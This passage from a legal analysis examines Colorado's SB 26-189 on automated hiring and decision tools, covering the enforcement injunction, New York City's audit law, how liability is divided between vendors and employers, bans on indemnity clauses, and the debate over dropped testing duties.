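No court has struck down SB 26-189 or suspended its duties, which still begin on January 1, 2027. But the April order expressly covers violations of "any legislation replacing or amending" the 2024 Act that the legislature enacted in the same session. SB 26-189 fits that description. (Polis signed it on May 14, a day after the session was due to end, but a court would be unlikely to exclude it for that reason, since governors often sign bills after legislators go home.)

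The order therefore seems to prevent the attorney general, the only official who can enforce the Act, from doing so for now. It also permanently bars enforcement for violations that occur during the pause, because the protection depends on when the violation happened, not when the attorney general sues.

| If the court rules on the injunction on | The order covers violations through | Failure to send the Denver disclosures by March 31, 2027 |
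|---|---|---|
| February 1, 2027 | February 15, 2027 | Not protected |
| April 1, 2027 | April 15, 2027 | Protected |

The attorney general might argue in the second case that the violation continued after April 15, because the applicants still hadn't received their disclosures. The employer would answer that the violation occurred in March, when it missed the deadline. If an applicant asked for a human review in May and the employer ignored the request, that would be a separate violation outside the protected period.

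Sources also disagree about whether the order protects anyone besides xAI. According to The Denver Gazette, the promise in an April 24 motion was only that Weiser wouldn't enforce the law against xAI. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the agreement the same way. But the order contains no such limit, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes it as a general pause on enforcement. The judge denied xAI's motion as moot and granted the federal government's instead, so a promise in xAI's motion wouldn't necessarily limit the order.

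The general reading fits the text better, but a company would be unwise to rely on it and ignore the Act. Griswold, who automatically replaces Weiser as the defendant, could ask the court to narrow or end the order, particularly if xAI misses its deadline or drops the case.

That deadline depends on what "final adoption" means. If it means the attorney general's adoption of the rules on November 19, xAI has until December 17, 2026. If the rules aren't final until they take effect on January 1, xAI has until January 29. The docket listed no request for an injunction when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated it on November 16, before either period could have begun.

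xAI will have a harder case against the new Act. The legislature removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the exception for diversity, which were the basis of the equal-protection claims. xAI could still argue that making a developer describe its tool's risks and limitations is compelled speech. Courts usually accept requirements to disclose plain facts about a product, though a vague duty to describe "harmful or inappropriate uses" gives xAI something to argue about. It may also have to show that the Act applies to it, which depends on whether it offers its Grok model for consequential decisions.

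Even a win for xAI might not help the Denver employer. xAI asked the court to prevent enforcement against itself, and the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal courts generally can't issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. The United States, as a party in its own right, could seek broader relief.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Outside this case, the federal government has also tried to discourage state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Department of Justice to challenge these laws. The administration followed the order with a National AI Legislative Framework in March 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

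Neither of these overrides SB 26-189. A president can't cancel a state statute by executive order. Congress can preempt state law, and so can a federal agency acting under authority from Congress. But Congress has been reluctant to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January.

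Another federal proposal, released in July 2026, specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The legislature had already repealed that ban two months earlier. The title of Arnold & Porter's article indicates that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wasn't satisfied with Colorado's narrower law either.

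The federal government objected that the 2024 Act pushed companies to change their systems' outputs. SB 26-189 lets a company use the same tool and get the same scores, as long as it explains them and reconsiders some decisions. An argument that federal law prohibits states from requiring altered outputs would therefore not apply to most of the new Act. A lawsuit is still possible, but for now no federal law excuses companies from complying.

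### What happened in New York City

New York City passed a disclosure law for hiring software, Local Law 144, in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for repeat violations.

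Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law. Some may have used no hiring software. Others may have decided that theirs wasn't covered, because the city's rules apply only if the tool's output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides a conclusion based on other factors. Employers make that judgment privately, so an outsider who finds no audit can't check it. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the audit system and similarly concluded that unclear definitions had left companies and auditors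 to decide what the law meant in practice.

The state comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), is better evidence that the city missed violations. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city relied mainly on complaints but had received only two. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, operators misdirected 75% of them.

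Colorado's law has some advantages over New York's. Its maximum penalty is much higher, its definition covers more tools, and its presumption makes it harder for an employer to decide quietly that a ranking didn't matter. Each rejected applicant should also receive a personal explanation, which gives them something specific to complain about if it is wrong.

Applicants who get neither a notice nor an explanation won't know to complain. If the Colorado Department of Law waits for complaints, it will hear mostly about companies that tried to comply but did it badly. It could find companies that didn't try by checking the application pages of employers known to buy ranking software and, once the court order allows, sending subpoenas to those with no notice. Vendors' customer lists would be a good place to start, since each vendor has to send its documentation to every deployer and keep records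 showing that it did.

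## Who is liable when an automated decision discriminates

Only the attorney general can sue a company over a missing notice or a vague explanation. People who suffer discrimination can still rely on their existing rights and remedies under state and federal law, which section 1706(4) preserves. Section 1707 sets out how Colorado's discrimination laws apply to developers and deployers.

The main law for the Denver applicant is the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act (CADA), which prohibits employers from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and disability. An employment case under CADA starts with a charge filed with the Colorado Civil Rights Division within 300 days, so the applicant has until December 26, 2027 to file one over the March 1 rejection.

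Suppose the applicant is a woman, and the vendor trained its tool on the hiring records of past customers, who mostly hired men. As a result, the tool ranks women below equally qualified men. She may not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Colorado courts usually follow federal law on these questions, and under federal law a hiring practice can be illegal if it disadvantages one sex without a good business reason.

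### What section 1707 changes

Under section 1707(1), a developer or deployer "may be held liable" under state discrimination laws for a decision that a covered automated decision-making technology (ADMT) materially influenced. This adds little for employers, because the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act (CADA) already covered them. It matters more for vendors, which don't hire the people their tools rank and could argue that employment law doesn't apply to them.

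The Act creates no new right to sue, so an applicant suing a vendor still has to find a part of CADA that applies to vendors. The most likely one is its ban on aiding and abetting discrimination, which covers more than employers, though a court might require proof that the vendor knew what its tool was doing. An earlier Colorado bill would have let people file complaints against developers directly with the Civil Rights Division. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a judge in California ruled that a rejected applicant could pursue claims under federal law against a hiring-software company as an agent of the employers that used its software.

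If both companies are liable, the court divides fault between them according to their relative share. The developer is liable only to the extent that two conditions hold:

- the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for; and
- the tool materially influenced the decision.

The first condition is met if any one of its verbs applies. A vendor that advertises its tool as a way to choose whom to lay off can't escape liability with a contract clause that forbids that use.

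The second condition puts employers in an awkward position. An employer that wants to avoid the Act's notices and reviews will argue that the tool did not materially influence the decision. If it wins that argument, the employer, not the vendor, bears all the liability for the discrimination.

Deployers remain liable for their own acts and omissions. Complying with the Act is not in itself a defense, so an employer that sent every disclosure on time is still liable for a discriminatory rejection. The employer also cannot excuse the rejection by showing that software chose the top 20 applicants.

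Section 1707 covers only state discrimination laws. If the applicant also sues under a federal law such as Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, federal rules determine who is liable for that claim.

### Dividing a $100,000 award

Suppose the applicant wins $100,000 under CADA, two years' pay in a $50,000 job. The court sets the employer's fault at 70%, because it never looked at applicants ranked below 20th although the vendor had advised it to, and the vendor's at 30%, because it never compared men's and women's scores. The employer owes $70,000 and the vendor $30,000. Section 1707(2) divides fault for the violation without distinguishing between kinds of award, so the vendor's share can include wages for a job it never offered.

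The result changes if the employer used the tool against the vendor's instructions. In its documentation, the vendor warns against using the tool for jobs where most applicants are changing careers. If this was such a job, the vendor can argue that it never intended or contracted for this use. If the court agrees, the vendor owes nothing, and the employer probably owes the full $100,000.

The vendor might make the same argument if the employer ignored its advice to open some résumés from the bottom half. That argument should fail, because the employer was still using the tool for what the vendor sold it to do, which was to rank applicants for an office job. If every ignored precaution ended a vendor's liability, vendors could protect themselves by writing instructions that nobody has time to follow. The ignored advice is a better reason to increase the employer's share of the liability than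 to excuse the vendor.

An applicant who proves intentional discrimination could recover compensatory and punitive damages on top of back pay and front pay, under *Section 24-34-405* of the Colorado Revised Statutes. The statute caps the compensatory and punitive damages according to the employer's size. The caps range from $10,000 for employers with up to four employees to $300,000 for those with more than 500, according to Littler's *Major Changes to Colorado Discrimination Law Will Negatively Impact Employers*, an article on the 2013 amendment that introduced them. The cap for an employer with 101 to 200 employees is $100,000.

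Section 1707 doesn't specify whether a court should apply the cap before or after it divides fault. Suppose an employer's cap is $100,000, and a jury awards $200,000 in these damages and finds the employer 70% at fault. If the court divides fault first, the employer's share is $140,000, which the cap reduces to $100,000. If the court applies the cap first, the employer owes 70% of $100,000, or $70,000.

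### When one company can't pay

Under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect the whole award from any one of the defendants. An earlier Colorado bill would have applied that rule to developers and deployers. Section 1707(4) instead provides that the section doesn't create such liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law". Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) overstates this provision by describing the Act as ruling out joint and several liability. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) says more accurately that the Act doesn't create it.

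Under the existing rule, Section 13-21-111.5 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, each defendant in a lawsuit over a death or an injury "to person or property" pays only for its own percentage of the fault. Joint liability applies only to those who "consciously conspire and deliberately pursue a common plan" to commit a wrongful act, as when an employer asks a vendor to adjust a tool to exclude women and the vendor agrees.

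If this rule covers the Denver case and the vendor goes bankrupt, the applicant loses the vendor's $30,000. She could lose it even if the vendor is solvent, because the same statute lets a defendant blame a company that nobody has sued. If she sues only the employer, the employer has 90 days from the start of the lawsuit to name the vendor as partly at fault. She should therefore sue both companies from the start.

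| Situation | Employer pays | Vendor pays | Applicant receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault is 70% and 30%, and both can pay | $70,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| The employer used the tool in a way the vendor ruled out | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| The vendor is bankrupt and each company owes only its share | $70,000 | $0 | $70,000 |
| The employer is bankrupt and each company owes only its share | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
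| The vendor is bankrupt and the employer owes the full award | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

The rule may not cover discrimination, since losing a job opportunity is not obviously an injury to person or property. The applicant can also argue that CADA already made an employer fully responsible for its own hiring decisions and that section 1706(4) preserves that remedy. On that reading, dividing fault would determine only what the two companies owe each other. The employer would reply that the Act requires courts to divide fault and has no provision making one company pay the other's share.

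The applicant's reading is more sensible, because the employer's reading would give rejected applicants weaker protection than before whenever an employer bought its software from a company that later went out of business. But the text is open enough that a court could adopt the employer's reading.

### Contract clauses that the Act voids

Software contracts often require the customer to indemnify the vendor, which means paying whatever the vendor owes if someone sues. Under such a clause, the Denver vendor could pass its $30,000 liability to the employer and would have less reason to fix its tool.

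Section 1707(7) voids contract clauses that indemnify, defend or hold harmless a developer or deployer against damages for its own acts or omissions that violate Colorado discrimination law. The ban applies to developers and deployers alike, so a large employer can't make a small vendor pay for the employer's own discrimination. Marmor and colleagues advise companies to review their vendor contracts immediately.

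The ban shouldn't prevent a company from promising to pay for its own mistakes. If the employer has to pay the full $100,000, for example, its contract should still be able to require the vendor to reimburse the part that the vendor caused. The text could be clearer, because it refers to "the developer's or deployer's own acts" without specifying that these must be the acts of the company receiving the indemnity. But Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a press release from the sponsors' side, describes the ban as covering liability that arises solely from a party's own actions.

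The ban also covers clauses that have "the effect of" an indemnity. Many contracts limit a vendor's liability to the fees the customer paid, say $6,000. If the employer paid the whole award and could recover only $6,000 of the vendor's $30,000 share, the limit would save the vendor $24,000. A court could treat the limit as holding the vendor harmless. The vendor would argue that section 1707(7)(c) protects ordinary business terms and that a limit on liability isn't an indemnity.

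Other details depend on how companies write their contracts:

- **Broad clauses.** The Act voids "the provision", so a single clause covering discrimination, copyright and data breaches might fail entirely. Separate clauses are safer.
- **Federal claims.** The ban covers only Colorado discrimination law. A vendor could keep an indemnity for Title VII claims, and companies settling a lawsuit under both laws would have a reason to attribute the payment to the federal claim.
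- **Old contracts.** The ban has no exception for contracts signed before 2027. A vendor could argue that Colorado's constitution, which prohibits retrospective laws, protects a clause from 2025.

### Unintended uses and insurance

Despite the ban, a developer can still enforce an indemnity against a deployer that misuses a tool, provided the developer did not intend, market or contract for that use and had met its documentation duties under section 1702. Suppose the employer uses the résumé ranker to choose whom to dismiss, although the documentation forbids this, and a dismissed employee sues both companies. The vendor shouldn't owe damages, but it may spend $40,000 on lawyers to establish that. The contract can require the employer to cover those legal fees.

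Insurance remains legal, and it can leave a victim better off because an insurer may be able to pay when a small vendor can't. An insurer can also charge a vendor more if it doesn't test its product, while an indemnity clause often just moves the cost to whichever company had less bargaining power.

Colorado already takes this approach to construction contracts. The section of the Colorado Revised Statutes that divides fault also voids clauses that make one construction business pay for another's negligence. Businesses may still require each other to carry insurance. The legislature said it wanted to stop businesses from using contracts to avoid responsibility for their own negligence.

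Under the construction law, a contractor that adds another business to its insurance policy can be required to cover only the harm that the contractor itself causes. Section 1707 of SB 26-189 has no such limit, so a software vendor might require customers to buy a policy that covers the vendor's own discrimination. The customers would then pay for the vendor's fault through their premiums. A court could void that requirement because it is in effect an indemnity, but the vendor would cite the Act's express protection for insurance.

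### How disclosures help someone prove discrimination

The Denver applicant learns from the notice and the rejection letter that software ranked her. She can ask for the vendor's name, which she needs to bring a claim against the vendor. The data the tool used may also contain a clue to discrimination, such as attendance at a women's college or a period of parental leave.

EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay argue in *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) that people need these disclosures to bring civil rights claims, because otherwise they have to prove both that a company used a tool and how it affected them.

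Even a very detailed letter is about one person, though, and discrimination by software often shows up only in a comparison of groups. Suppose 100 women and 100 men applied for the Denver job, and the tool's top 20 contained 4 women and 16 men:

women's selection rate = 4 ÷ 100 = 4%

men's selection rate = 16 ÷ 100 = 16%

ratio = 4% ÷ 16% = 0.25

Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. If the tool had picked 20 people at random, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. These figures would be good evidence for the applicant, but the employer could still try to show that the ranking predicted job performance.

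The Act lets an applicant see her own score but doesn't entitle her to anyone else's, and it doesn't require the employer to calculate selection rates or record applicants' sex. To get the ranked list of applicants, she would probably need an investigation by the Civil Rights Division or a court's help in a lawsuit. The Act's record-keeping duty makes it more likely that the list still exists, but she may have to decide whether to file a charge before she can see it.

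The developer's documentation doesn't fill this gap, because the August draft didn't require developers to disclose test results. The law firm Ogletree Deakins noted that stronger disclosure rules could help employers choose which tools to buy. Applicants would benefit less because the documentation goes to employers, though an applicant who sued could ask for it. A vendor's report that women scored lower would also make it hard for an employer to claim it didn't know.

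### The argument over the duties the legislature dropped

The 2024 Act would have required reasonable care, risk-management programs and annual assessments of a system's potential impact on people, all meant to catch a problem like this before anyone lost a job. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, algorithmic discrimination now falls under existing discrimination law and the new rules on dividing fault instead. Individuals didn't lose a right to sue, because only the attorney general could have enforced the 2024 Act.

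EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) objects that the legislature removed "many important safety and testing requirements". In their July comments, EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay criticized the 60-day cure period because, by the time a company corrects a violation, someone else may have the job or the apartment, and a house that the person hoped to finance may be gone. Lawsuits have the same problem. A court can award the Denver applicant two years' pay, but that award does nothing for the other women in the ranking who never sue. Testing the tool before it went on sale could have protected all of them.

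Businesses argued that the duties cost too much. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports fears that companies with employees or customers in Colorado would face significant costs, and concern in the technology industry that companies would avoid the state. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* mentions criticism that the law would stifle innovation. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both the 2024 Act and its replacement, said in a Colorado Senate Democrats press release that the new bill protects consumers without being onerous for businesses.

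The 2024 Act never took effect, so nobody could observe its cost, and none of these sources measures it. The complaint is plausible for a company with 60 employees and one hiring tool, because it may have nobody who can assess a vendor's model. It is less convincing for the smallest companies, because the 2024 Act already excused many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk programs and assessments. It is weakest for vendors, which can test a product once for all their customers. The legislature could have kept a testing duty for vendors and dropped the paperwork for everyone else.

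Goodwin expects many companies to keep testing anyway. Because they can no longer pass liability for discrimination to each other by contract, they may want evidence that they took reasonable care. Developers also have a reason to define their tools' intended uses clearly, so that they aren't liable for uses they never tested.

This incentive is much stronger for vendors than for their customers. Suppose a good test costs $20,000 a year, and each employer that uses the tool has a 2% annual chance of losing a $100,000 case, with fault again split 70/30.

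| | Expected cost of discrimination cases per year |
|---|---|
| One employer | 2% × $70,000 = $1,400 |
| A vendor with 200 customers | 200 × 2% × $30,000 = $120,000 |

The vendor should pay for the test even if it prevents only a fifth of these losses. The employer would save money by not testing, unless it hires enough people to make its risk far higher. The 2% is invented, and the real figure may be much lower because it is hard for applicants to get the group-level results they need.

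Other laws will require some assessments. California requires them when a business covered by its privacy law uses ADMT for significant decisions, according to EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. The Colorado Privacy Act requires them for some uses of personal data, but it doesn't cover job applicants, so it wouldn't require the Denver employer to assess its résumé ranker.

Liability can also discourage testing. A vendor that finds its tool gives women lower scores has to report a known limitation to its customers, and an applicant's lawyer can later use the test as evidence. Under the 2024 Act, a company could point to its risk program as proof of reasonable care. SB 26-189 offers no such protection, but a court may assign a smaller share of fault to a company that tested its tool and fixed the problems it found than to one that never tested. Not testing is therefore risky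 for a vendor with hundreds of customers.
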